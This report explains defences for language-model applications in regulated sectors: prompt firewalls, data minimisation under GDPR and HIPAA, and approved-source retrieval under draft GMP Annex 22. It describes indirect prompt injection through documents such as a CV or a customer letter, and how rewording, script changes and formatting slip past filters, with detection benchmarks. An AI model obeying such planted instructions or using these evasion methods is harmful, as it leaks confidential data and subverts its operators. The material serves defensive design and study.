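# Prompt firewalls, minimal retrieval and approved-source retrieval for language models in regulated settings

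## How information enters and leaves a language model application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Banks, hospitals, drug makers and public bodies usually put one inside an application that takes a person's question, looks up relevant documents, sends the question and documents to the model, and displays the reply. Some of this text is confidential and some may be malicious, and three kinds of control address these risks. A prompt firewall checks text going into and out of the model and allows, alters or blocks it. Data minimisation means using only the personal or confidential data needed for the stated purpose. Controlled retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) draws answers from a document store that holds only approved sources, with recorded versions and a controlled process for changes.

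A bank's internal assistant is an example of such an application. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), many of the first large generative-AI projects in finance were tools for looking things up, not for choosing investments. OpenAI, which supplies the model for Morgan Stanley's assistant, says the assistant answers financial advisers' questions from a library of 100,000 documents. Goldman Sachs also has an assistant, and Fortune (2025) described its models as firewalled within the bank. That is an ordinary network firewall, which controls connections between computers, whereas a prompt firewall inspects the text itself.

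In this report, a setting is "regulated" if someone must be able to show which data went into an answer, for what purpose, from which source and under whose authority. The laws that impose this duty differ by sector. Even a correct answer fails to meet it if nobody can establish where the answer came from. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that underwriters later call unsuitable for the customer's income. A complaint reaches the bank's reviewers months after the conversation, and they need to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it used, and who approved them. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration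 files and email threads. They would also keep a version history of the search index, since an assistant's answer depends on what the search found.

### Retrieval, step by step

An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next, and its training data normally does not include the bank's internal papers, so the application has to supply the necessary information with each call. It usually does this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The prompt is all the text the model receives for one answer, including the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved passages.

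Suppose a bank builds an assistant for its mortgage advisers, with a store that holds product rules, fee schedules and customers' files. Before the advisers can ask questions, a loading program splits every document into chunks, short sections that the store keeps and returns as units. A forty-page fee schedule might become a hundred chunks. A separate program, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on related topics have vectors that are close together. A specialised database, the vector store, stores the vectors.

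When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the vector store returns the chunks whose vectors are nearest. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question is at (0.8, 0.2), a chunk on early repayment is at (0.7, 0.3) and a chunk on branch opening hours is at (0.1, 0.9). The distances from the question are √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 and √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99, so the repayment chunk is nearer. The application pastes the text of the nearest few chunks, perhaps five, into the prompt.

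Vector distance does not account for dates, permissions or truth. Last year's fee schedule and this year's have nearly the same wording, and therefore nearly the same vectors, so a search by distance alone may return either. Such a search also ignores who is asking, so a trainee can retrieve chunks of the chairman's correspondence. Splitting documents into chunks can also cause errors. If a charge is in one chunk and its exception is in the next, the search may return only the charge. For these reasons, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* lists permissions, policy filters, testing and provenance as things that retrieval needs in addition to vector search. Provenance is the record of where a passage came from and which document version it belongs to.

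### One request, from login to log

An adviser asks the assistant whether a customer, Mrs Hall, can repay her five-year fixed-rate mortgage early and what it would cost. Information crosses a boundary at every stage of answering this question.

1. The adviser logs in. An identity enters the application, and a set of access rights comes with it. Weeger, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, connect those rights to the search, so that it returns only what this user may see.
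2. The question passes from the adviser to the application, already carrying a customer's name. Behind the screen it may go through several programs. In a sample chatbot from Microsoft, a back-end program works out what the user wants, a routing service forwards the request and a search service runs the query.
3. The query goes into the document store and chunks come out: a page of the fee schedule, a passage from Mrs Hall's file, a letter that arrived last month. Each of these texts crossed an earlier boundary when someone loaded it, and the letter came from outside the bank altogether.
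4. The application joins its own instructions, the question and the chunks into one prompt. Text from the bank, from an employee and from a member of the public, which until now sat in separate places under separate rules, becomes a single string.
5. The prompt goes to the model. If an outside company hosts the model, everything in the prompt leaves the bank at this moment.
6. The model's output comes back. It may be the answer, or it may be a request for a tool, such as a database query for the outstanding balance. In that case the application runs the query and sends the result to the model in a further prompt.
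7. The answer reaches the adviser, ideally with the source passages beside it. From there it can travel on to Mrs Hall, or to somebody else.
8. The application writes a log of who asked, what the prompt contained and what came back.

The outside provider gets most of the early attention. At Morgan Stanley, David Wu told OpenAI that one of the first questions is whether the company will train its public model on the bank's information, and credited the provider's agreement to retain no data. FINOS's *Information Leaked To Hosted Model*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, treats the model call as a "two-way trust boundary". The provider may keep or mishandle the data it receives, and the model's output may contain pieces of someone else's data. FINOS therefore wants contracts to cover encryption, retention limits and deletion. But a contract binds only the provider,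 and Sathiesh Veera, an architect at the telecoms company AT&T, pointed out on the podcast SE Radio that such terms do nothing against an attacker who tricks the model into disclosing company data. A bank can also run the model on its own machines, as Weeger and colleagues propose. This keeps data from going to the provider but does not change the other points where information enters or leaves the application.

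Both the duty of proof and security call for a full log. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests recording potentially the model's whole input and output, so that staff can notice an attacker's early attempts. But a full log is also a second copy of all the confidential information that passed through the application. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store* lists prompt logs among the places where data can leak, along with caches and the vectors themselves. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text from a vector, even though the vector is unreadable to a person. Someone who can query the store can also make a vector for a sentence about one company buying another and search for similar ones. From a very close match, they can learn that the bank is discussing the deal.

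### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Hostile text becomes a problem when the application joins everything into one prompt. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it sits in a document or tool result that the application adds. In David C's simple example of indirect injection, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who never uses the system has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The letter in Mrs Hall's file could contain a similar line, even though the adviser who asked the question had done nothing wrong.

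Older software had a similar weakness that developers have largely fixed. Careless programs used to insert a visitor's text directly into commands written in SQL, a database language, so visitors could add commands of their own. Parameterised queries keep the text separate from the command, so the database never executes the text. David C argues that this separation is not possible in an LLM. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and that calculation has no separate category for instructions.

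Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. In the models they study, one function maps every token to a vector, whoever wrote it. The word "should" gets the same vector in the bank's instructions as in a stranger's letter, and no tag of origin travels with it. Now suppose that someone tries to work out the origin from the vector, with trusted and untrusted text equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate anyone can reach is

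P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two populations of vectors are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At 0 the best guess is a coin toss. At 0.98 the error is 1%. It falls to zero only without any overlap, and shared vocabulary guarantees some.

Deeper inside the model, the vectors also carry context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it. They also argue that untrusted text feeds the same computation that produces refusals and tool requests, and that no finite amount of training can cover every way of re-encoding a message. This argument rules out a guarantee from within the model. It does not establish how rare the errors can become in practice, which is what a bank would want to know. It also does not apply to designs in which a program outside the model decides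 what the model's output may trigger.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit security foundation, ranks prompt injection first on its list of the ten most serious risks to LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Prompt injection would not have made the list if it were based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to the effort that teams put into stopping such attacks. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrate the threat.

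### Three failures, three controls

The question about Mrs Hall's mortgage can go wrong in three ways. A line hidden in the letter can redirect the model. A note about an illness, which is irrelevant to a repayment charge, can reach the provider, the log or a colleague who has no need to see it. The assistant can also quote last year's charge, even without an attack or a leak. All three roughly match entries in the OWASP list, which ranks disclosure of sensitive information second and misinformation, a broader category than outdated sources, seventh.

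A prompt firewall looks for hidden instructions by applying filters to text entering or leaving the application. Each filter is a single test, such as a pattern rule or a trained classifier. Filters on outgoing text may also catch some leaks, such as an account number in an answer. Firewalls are weak against rewording. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless other ways to say the same thing. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) describe changes of script, formatting and language that get an attack past a filter without changing its meaning. A firewall also doesn't stop last year's fee schedule, because the text is harmless even though it contains a wrong number.

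Data minimisation keeps the illness note out of the prompt. The application either never fetches the note or redacts it, which means removing or masking the sensitive parts of a text before passing it on. Veera's example on SE Radio is a customer who asks for the date and amount of their last payment. The model's output requests every column of the payments table, and the application can check whether the question needs more than a few of them. Data left out of the prompt cannot leak from the prompt, the provider's copy of it or the prompt log. The original remains in the bank's own systems, however, and Natanzi and Tang stress that leaks from document stores, logs and the model's own training each need a different remedy. Minimisation also does not protect against a hostile sentence in the text that remains, and it cannot withhold Mrs Hall's balance, because the calculation needs it.

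Controlled RAG is meant to stop an assistant from quoting last year's charge. The bank keeps a manifest, a register of approved documents and versions, usually with a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) for each, and the search covers only what the manifest lists. When someone approves a new fee schedule, it replaces the old one in the manifest. Restricting the search also gives some protection against indirect injection, since an attacker has to get a text past the approvers before the search can find it, but a user can still type a direct injection. The bank must still manage access rights separately, because an approved document may not be suitable for every reader. Customer letters are harder to control because nobody can vouch for them as a product team vouches for its fee schedule, so an assistant that needs them must take in unapproved text.

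The model can also answer incorrectly when the right page is in the prompt. FINOS (2026) warns that no reliable method confines a reply to the facts supplied, because the model blends them with what it retained from training. The bank may be able to prove that the current schedule was the only one in the store, but the adviser may still read out a charge that isn't on that schedule.

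## What two sets of rules ask of retrieval

European regulators have written in some detail about what a retrieval system may hold and how it may change. In October 2025, Germany's data protection authorities published guidance on RAG that applies to personal data in any sector. A draft annex on artificial intelligence in drug manufacturing, published by medicines regulators in July 2025, would keep LLMs out of the most important decisions. The draft and an older annex on computer systems also bear on the awkward question of how to control a RAG system whose model stays the same while its documents change.

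### What the German authorities want from a document store

Germany's federal and state data protection authorities agree common positions in a conference called the Datenschutzkonferenz. Its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) is an 18-page guide to how data protection law applies to RAG. The guide is not law, and a court could interpret the law differently. But the authorities that issued it also handle complaints, so a German bank or hospital has good reason to follow it. Meike Kamp, who chaired the conference that year, said in a press release (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2025) that RAG can reduce the risks to the people whose data a system uses, provided organisations design for data protection from the start.

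The authorities work through one typical case, in which an organisation runs the whole system on its own machines and its documents contain personal data that staff are supposed to be able to find. Ideally, every fact in an answer comes from those documents and the model contributes only the language. The authorities admit in a footnote that current technology does not always achieve this.

Data minimisation starts with choosing which documents to include. The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that an organisation need not add more personal data to the store than necessary. A mortgage assistant, for example, does not need personnel files, even if loading the whole file server would be more convenient. The organisation also has to check regularly that its documents are current and complete. Outdated documents lead to incorrect statements about people, and data protection law separately requires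 accuracy.

The next step is to clean the documents before splitting them into chunks. The authorities say that staff should remove headers, footers and page numbers, which disturb the search, and that the organisation must remove or anonymise personal data that the system does not need. They do not explain why the personal data should be dealt with at this stage, but one possible reason is that deleting a sentence before splitting takes only one edit. Neighbouring chunks in RAG often overlap, so a sentence about an illness can end up in two chunks and influence two vectors.

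Cleaning only works for data that nobody needs. Many details are necessary for one task and irrelevant to another, so the authorities rely on roles to control who sees them. A database can show a record to one employee and hide it from another, but an LLM cannot do this with facts it has learned. The authorities therefore see an advantage in keeping personal data in a separate store. They accept that this store may even hold health data or criminal records if the organisation meets the legal requirements, because the data does not stay in the model unless someone trains the model on it.

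Under the guidance, employees who use the system for several purposes need several roles, and they must have the right one before they search. Suppose a hospital clerk handles admissions in the morning and billing in the afternoon. The billing role should give access to the list of procedures and the insurer's details but not the psychiatric notes. This may mean dividing a document before loading it, since a discharge letter can contain all three. The authorities also want organisations to ask whether turning a text into vectors still serves the purpose they collected it for, because vectors make new kinds of search possible. A bank that collected complaint letters to settle complaints could search them for every customer who has written about debt or depression.

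The authorities advise keeping documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources out of the store, because organisations have to tell people what data they process about them, which is hard to do for a document of unknown origin. This reason has little to do with prompt injection, although the guidance does mention attackers who plant false data in a store. Knowing where a document came from does not make its contents safe. The letter in Mrs Hall's file, from the mortgage example, would probably be allowed into the store because the bank knows who sent it, but it could still contain a hidden instruction.

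An organisation may use outside databases if it has checked that doing so is lawful and that their contents are suitable and accurate. The authorities say that web search usually does not meet these requirements. They do not explain why, but an organisation could hardly check a page before the search finds it. An assistant with open web access would therefore need a special justification in Germany, at least when it handles personal data.

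Deletion is one of the strongest arguments for RAG in the guidance. Each entry in the vector store has an address, so staff can delete one person's data or everything past its retention date. They also have to delete it from the source documents, or the next reload would presumably bring it back. People's rights to see, correct and delete their data also extend to prompts and outputs. The authorities do not spell it out, but this implies that a bank that logs every conversation in full must be able to find a particular customer's data in that log too.

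None of this changes the model, which may have learned personal data about a great many people even if the organisation's store holds only ten carefully cleaned documents. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, adding RAG does not make that training lawful. The authorities suggest a smaller model as a partial remedy, since it may have memorised less. A smaller model is often enough for a RAG system because the system takes its facts from the documents.

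A less visible problem arises when the model combines retrieved data with what it has learned. Suppose a hospital's complaints office asks for a summary of a complaint against a surgeon. The retrieved chunks contain only the complaint, but the model has learned from old press reports that someone once sued the surgeon, so the summary is harsher, even though it doesn't mention the lawsuit. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that this kind of linking can breach purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use personal data only for compatible purposes, without leaving a sign in the output. It expects organisations to work out effective countermeasures at the design stage but does not name any.

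The risk is probably greater for a prominent surgeon than for Mrs Hall because, as the authorities note, models are bad at facts that were rare in their training data. To improve accuracy, the authorities suggest instructing the model to answer only from the supplied sources. This might also reduce linking, but the model may not follow the instruction, and a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot tell whether it did.

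### The legal test in Europe and the United States

The advice on minimisation is based on Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Necessity can only be judged against a purpose, so Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and bars them from later processing it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

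Mrs Hall's question shows how the parts of the test differ. The purpose is to find out whether she can repay early and what it would cost. Her balance, her mortgage product and the end date of her fixed rate are all necessary. The note about her illness is irrelevant. Her record of monthly payments is somewhat relevant to the mortgage, but it isn't necessary if the bank can calculate the charge from the balance alone. The word "adequate" sets a lower limit on the data. If a redaction program mistook the end date of the fixed rate for a date of birth and masked it, the assistant would have too little data to answer correctly.

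In the GDPR, "processing" includes storing data, searching it and sending it to someone else, so the test should apply separately to the store, the search and the prompt, although this is an inference from the law's wording. The German authorities discuss minimisation mainly as a decision about what to store, but that can't be sufficient on its own. A bank may properly keep files on 50,000 mortgage customers in one store, but an adviser's question usually concerns one customer, and often a single line in that customer's file. The guidance does not describe the further step of cutting the retrieved text down to that line.

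The United States has a similar test for health information in the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them must make reasonable efforts to limit the patient data they use, disclose or request to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose.

HIPAA is more specific about procedure than the GDPR. An organisation must identify which groups of staff need which categories of patient data, and under what conditions. It can write a standard protocol for routine disclosures, but must review other disclosures individually against set criteria. It may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. This suggests that a billing assistant that pasted the full record into every prompt would be hard to defend.

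However, the minimum necessary standard has a large exception for treatment. It does not apply when an organisation discloses data to a healthcare provider for treatment, or when a provider requests data for that purpose. Other exceptions cover disclosures to the patient, uses or disclosures that the patient has authorised or the law requires, and disclosures to the federal health department for enforcement. So if a doctor's software assistant requests a patient's history from another hospital to treat the patient, the standard does not limit the request. The standard still applies when a hospital uses its own records internally, although the hospital's policy may give the treating team access to the whole record if the policy states why they need it.

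The GDPR's minimisation rule has no exception for treatment. Treating a patient is a purpose that makes a lot of data necessary, and Article 5(2) requires the hospital to demonstrate this. A German and an American doctor might see the same pages, but an American supplier that built its retrieval system around the US treatment exception could not assume that the design would satisfy a German authority.

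### Why draft Annex 22 keeps LLMs out of critical uses

Companies that make medicines for the EU market must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a body of rules on premises, staff, records and testing. Annex 11 to these rules, whose current version dates from 2011, covers computerised systems. In July 2025 regulators opened a consultation on a new Annex 22 on AI, a revised Annex 11 and a revised chapter on documentation. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working under the European Medicines Agency (EMA) prepared all three in cooperation with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates.

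PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a six-page draft about machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model used in these applications must be static, meaning it does not adapt its performance during use by taking in new data, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. A model that inspects photographs of tablets could meet both conditions if the manufacturer trained it once and then froze it, and if the same photograph always gave the same result.

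LLMs usually fail the second condition. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the application normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "must" has a probability of 70% and "may" has 20%, about one answer in five will contain "may" at that point, which is a serious difference in a manufacturing instruction. The draft goes straight from its two definitions to the conclusion that LLMs and other generative AI should not have critical uses, without giving a separate reason such as the danger of invented facts.

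Randomness alone is a rather weak ground for exclusion. A manufacturer can remove most of the variation by having the application always choose the most probable token, and it can keep using one fixed version of a model. Brian Drapeau (2026) offers better reasons in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, though without arguing for a ban. The draft requires manufacturers to test a model on data that was not used to train it, but a company that buys an LLM usually can't find out what was in the training data. The draft also requires a record of which features of the input led to a decision, but an LLM's explanation of its own answer is only more generated text. Confidence scores are also a problem, because a high token probability does not mean that a statement is true. A provider that hosts the model can also change it without the manufacturer noticing.

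Outside critical applications, the draft permits LLMs only if qualified and trained staff always take responsibility for making sure that the output suits its intended use. Manufacturers may also consider the draft's other principles "where applicable". It is not obvious whether a retrieval assistant counts as a critical application. Looking up a procedure for a training course seems harmless. But if an operator asks how long a cleaned vessel may stand before use and acts on the answer, a mistake could affect a batch of medicine. Whether that impact is "direct" might depend on whether the operator has to open the approved procedure before acting.

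Human review has limits even when the reviewers are competent. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug maker that used a tool to classify incidents by risk. Its quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. A later comparison by site showed that one packaging site had only ever received medium or low ratings. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products and relied on words such as "sterile", so it underrated incidents described in other terms, including some that should have been high-risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data was not part of its training.

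Under the draft, a manufacturer that has tested a model less because a person makes the final decision must monitor that person's training and consistency, as with any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output. Bhandari considers monitoring the reviewer the harder part, because most teams know more about testing software than about proving that a reviewer is consistent. The case also suggests that checking every output would not have been enough, since the quality team was already doing that and the pattern appeared only when someone looked at several months of results together.

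### Objections and the state of the draft

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22. Many respondents objected to excluding a whole technology. They wanted the rules to depend on the intended use, its importance for GMP, and the controls and oversight around it, according to an industry conference report by Paris (2026), *European GMP Regulations*. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters were considering such a change. The rules would then depend less on whether a model is deterministic and more on its impact on patients and products and how the manufacturer reduces the risk.

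Drapeau supports this approach by comparing LLMs to human operators, who also respond differently to the same situation on different days. GMP deals with this variation by training operators, assessing them and making a named person accountable, and has never required them to be deterministic. Drapeau would likewise assess a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, and repeat the assessment when any of these changes. Drapeau acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Operators can watch the process they carry out, but someone reviewing an LLM's answer sees only the finished text, and an incorrect answer is worded just as confidently as a correct one. Drapeau therefore thinks reviewers should have to show that they can spot specific errors, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure.

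The EMA held a workshop on the issue on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in public on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA page announcing the event, the agency wanted to know how far "guardrails", which include prompt firewalls, can prevent, detect or contain invented data and incorrect recommendations. It also asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, how they could stay effective when the model changes, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for an LLM under any combination of guardrails and human oversight. The EMA said it expected a report from the workshop but did not commit to any outcome in the announcement.

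Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November 2026, and no adopted version seems to have come out by early December. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a fourth-quarter target for giving the European Commission final texts of both Annex 22 and the revised Annex 11, and lists a meeting on 25 and 26 November. Even if the group meets that target, the Commission still has to publish the texts. For now, the exclusion of LLMs is a proposal that its drafters are reconsidering, and the 2011 version of Annex 11 remains in force.

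### A frozen model with a changing index

Suppose a drug maker has an assistant that answers questions from its standard operating procedures. The model stays at one version, and staff reload the document index every Sunday. The answer to a question q can be written as

answer = M(q, R(q, D))

where D is the index, R is the search that selects chunks from it, and M is the model. M and R remain the same from week to week. D changes, so the search may return different chunks, and the model may then give a different answer.

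This can happen even if nobody has changed the documents relevant to the question. Suppose the application puts the five nearest chunks into the prompt, and their distances from the question are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.20. On Sunday, staff add a new procedure containing a chunk at a distance of 0.16. That chunk takes fourth place, and the one at 0.20 drops out of the prompt. If the dropped chunk contained an exception to a cleaning rule, the assistant will now state the rule without the exception, even though both are still in the store, approved and current.

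Whether a model still counts as static after its index is reloaded depends on which part of the draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* one reads. The glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters are final, and reloading an index does not alter any parameters. The Datenschutzkonferenz likewise distinguishes retrieval from training, since an expanded prompt leaves the model unchanged. But the draft's section on scope describes static models as ones that do not adapt their performance "by incorporating new data", and a new index arguably changes the performance of the whole system in that way. The glossary's reading seems better, because the draft contrasts static models with those that learn continuously and automatically, whereas here people decide what to load. Whether the assistant is deterministic similarly depends on what "input" means. It could be deterministic if the input is the whole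 prompt, but if the input is only the user's question, the same input can give a different output after every reload. All of this is interpretation, as the draft does not mention retrieval.

Annex 11 does not mention it either. Clause 10, in the version published by the European Commission (2016), allows changes to a computerised system, including its configuration, only "in a controlled manner in accordance with a defined procedure". ECA Academy's *Change Control for Computerised Systems* notes that this is the annex's only requirement on change control, although manufacturers must also take account of Annex 15, on qualification and validation. Under clause 9, manufacturers should consider, based on risk, automatically recording GMP-relevant changes and deletions, and should document the reasons for them.

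The text leaves open whether a new index is a change to the system or just new data inside it. A laboratory database receives new results every day, and nobody files a change request for each one. But a test result does not normally affect how the database answers questions about other results, while a new chunk can displace an old one from the prompt. This makes the index more like a configuration. Clause 10.1 of draft Annex 22 gives some support to this view. It would require manufacturers to document changes to a model's surroundings, even to physical objects used as input, evaluate whether to retest the model, and justify any decision not to. But that clause is written for models within the draft's scope, so for an LLM in non-critical use it is at most a principle to consider.

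If the index counts as part of the system, the manufacturer may still not need a separate committee decision every Sunday, because one approved procedure could cover routine reloads. For each reload, staff would record which documents they added, replaced or withdrew, who approved the changes and why, perhaps in a register with versions and hashes. They would then put a fixed set of questions to the old and new indexes and compare the retrieved chunks and the answers. This would reveal the missing exception if one of the questions concerned it. If staff kept the old index, an inspector could also reconstruct an answer from an earlier week. Other changes require more work, as the table shows.

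| Change | What the rules' text covers | What follows by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reload the index with approved documents | Annex 11 requires a defined procedure for system changes but does not mention indexes | A standing procedure is enough, with a record and a fixed set of test questions |
| The manufacturer alters the chunk size or the number of chunks in a prompt | Annex 11 expressly includes system configurations | This needs its own assessment and a full test, because it can affect every answer |
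| The manufacturer replaces the embedding model | Annex 11 applies to this as a system change | Staff have to rebuild the whole index and repeat the full test |
| The provider updates the LLM | Annex 11 applies; draft Annex 22 would require an evaluation for models within its scope | The contract has to guarantee advance notice, or the manufacturer cannot start its procedure in time |
| A new site starts using the assistant | Draft Annex 22 includes changes to the process around a model within its scope | Staff should test questions from the new site first, as in Bhandari's case |

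A weekly schedule also creates a delay. If a revised procedure takes effect on Monday morning, the assistant will quote the old one until the following Sunday, even if the manufacturer has followed its change procedure exactly. For a correction that affects safety, staff would need a tested way to remove the old version from the index the same day.

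## How a prompt firewall screens text: a framework for banks

The European rules cover which documents a system may hold and how those documents may change, but they don't specify how software should inspect the text that flows through the system. Banks can start with FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, a control in its AI governance framework. It describes where to put filters and what they should detect, but it sets no minimum detection rate, so each bank has to work out how good its filters need to be.

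FINOS compares a prompt firewall to a web application firewall, a program that checks incoming web traffic for known attacks and filters the website's replies. Both programs sit between an application and its users. The comparison works less well for detection, because a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence, while an attack on a website often contains recognizable code.

### Where the filters go

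The main principle in the FINOS control is to filter text wherever it crosses between zones of trust or parts of the system. The mortgage assistant in the earlier example has four such places.

| Place | What the filters look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Injection, abuse, and private data that the user did not need to type | An adviser pastes in Mrs Hall's whole file |
| Retrieved data | Private text that should not be in the store | A medical note in a customer's file |
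| Traffic to outside services | Confidential text on its way to a hosted LLM or embedding model | A plan for an unannounced product |
| Model output | Leaked data, offensive language, excessive length, and the wrong format or language | Another customer's balance appears in the answer |

Banks need to filter retrieved data before turning it into vectors, because ordinary security tools can't read a vector or remove a name from it. FINOS also suggests that banks consider real-time filters for this data, but its stated aim there is privacy, and it lists injection detection only under user input. A bank that followed the list literally would check the adviser's harmless question about Mrs Hall for injection but skip the letter in her file, which might contain a hidden instruction. FINOS does say that automated safety checks should ideally cover all traffic between components, so it seems reasonable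 to read the control as including injection checks on retrieved chunks.

Some output checks look for indirect signs of an attack. If the assistant suddenly answers in another language, or returns prose where the application expected a table of figures, someone may have manipulated it. Even a refusal can be worth an alarm, because the failed attack still got past the input filter and the sender may be probing for a weakness.

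### How a filter reaches a verdict

Before applying any test, a firewall should normalise the text, which means converting different ways of writing the same characters into one form. For example, it removes invisible characters and replaces letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble. Without this step, a rule that matches a particular word will miss a copy with one substituted letter. These replacements would garble a customer's name written in Greek, so the firewall should test a normalised copy and leave the original unchanged.

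The simplest test is a pattern rule, which flags text that contains a listed word or matches a specified format. FINOS considers such rules effective for email addresses, company terms and known malicious code, but weak against injections written to avoid them. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the pattern rules of his own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. The rules caught 64% of the attacks in the first benchmark, 55% in the second and 85% in the third. The rates varied mostly with the kind of attack. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without such wording.

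Pattern rules can also flag a lot of harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared injection detectors, using a simple rule-based filter as a baseline. On ordinary test data, the filter raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of attacks. On a set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and similar subjects, it flagged 23%. Such a filter would frustrate a bank's security team by flagging harmless text about attacks, which the team writes routinely.

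Detectors for personal data start with patterns and add calculations. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the other digits, so a program can check whether a 16-digit string could be a real card number. A random string passes one time in ten, so the check removes 90% of the false alarms from order numbers and similar strings. Names have no fixed shape, so detecting them takes a trained model. Secrets such as passwords and access keys fall between these two cases. Some keys begin with a standard prefix, and others can be detected because they look random. Private facts in plain language are the hardest to detect. "My husband has just lost his job" contains no name or number, but a customer might not want it in a prompt log.

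Some tools also store past attacks as vectors and flag any new text that is close enough to one of them, using the same kind of search as RAG. This catches some rewordings of known attacks, but as Munirathinam points out, it can't catch an attack whose meaning is unlike that of any stored attack.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the firewall flags everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Shire and Kim tested one classifier that FINOS lists, a small open model from the company ProtectAI. At the default threshold of 0.50, it caught 86% of attacks and flagged 22% of the harmless security-related prompts. At 0.002, the value that gave the best overall result on a separate tuning set, it caught 91% of attacks and flagged 32%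 of the harmless prompts.

Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Their subject is "decision models", a recent group of products marketed as faster and cheaper than a full LLM for classification, but the advice also applies to injection classifiers.

Tuning the threshold has limits, however. Shire and Kim trained a classifier that caught 98% of attacks with 1% false positives on text like its training data, but it flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Over the whole harmless test set, which included prompts written specially for the test, about a third of the scores were above 0.9 and most of the rest were below 0.1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore unblock very few prompts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold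 and found none that kept overall performance high while bringing false positives on the public prompts below 10%. In a typical example, a simpler classifier in the same study gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that make a legal research tool resist hijacking.

Shire and Kim also tried retraining with 419 harmless examples that contained security vocabulary. False positives fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. A bank that asked its supplier to fix over-blocking could easily get a similar improvement, one that shows up in the supplier's test but that staff hardly notice.

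The share of harmless text flagged also varies with subject matter. In the same study, two other classifiers flagged about 1% of harmless questions about company finances but about 25% of harmless legal texts from European Court of Human Rights cases. One of the two averages varied a lot between training runs. Still, it would be sensible for a bank to test a firewall in its legal and complaints departments separately from its mortgage desk.

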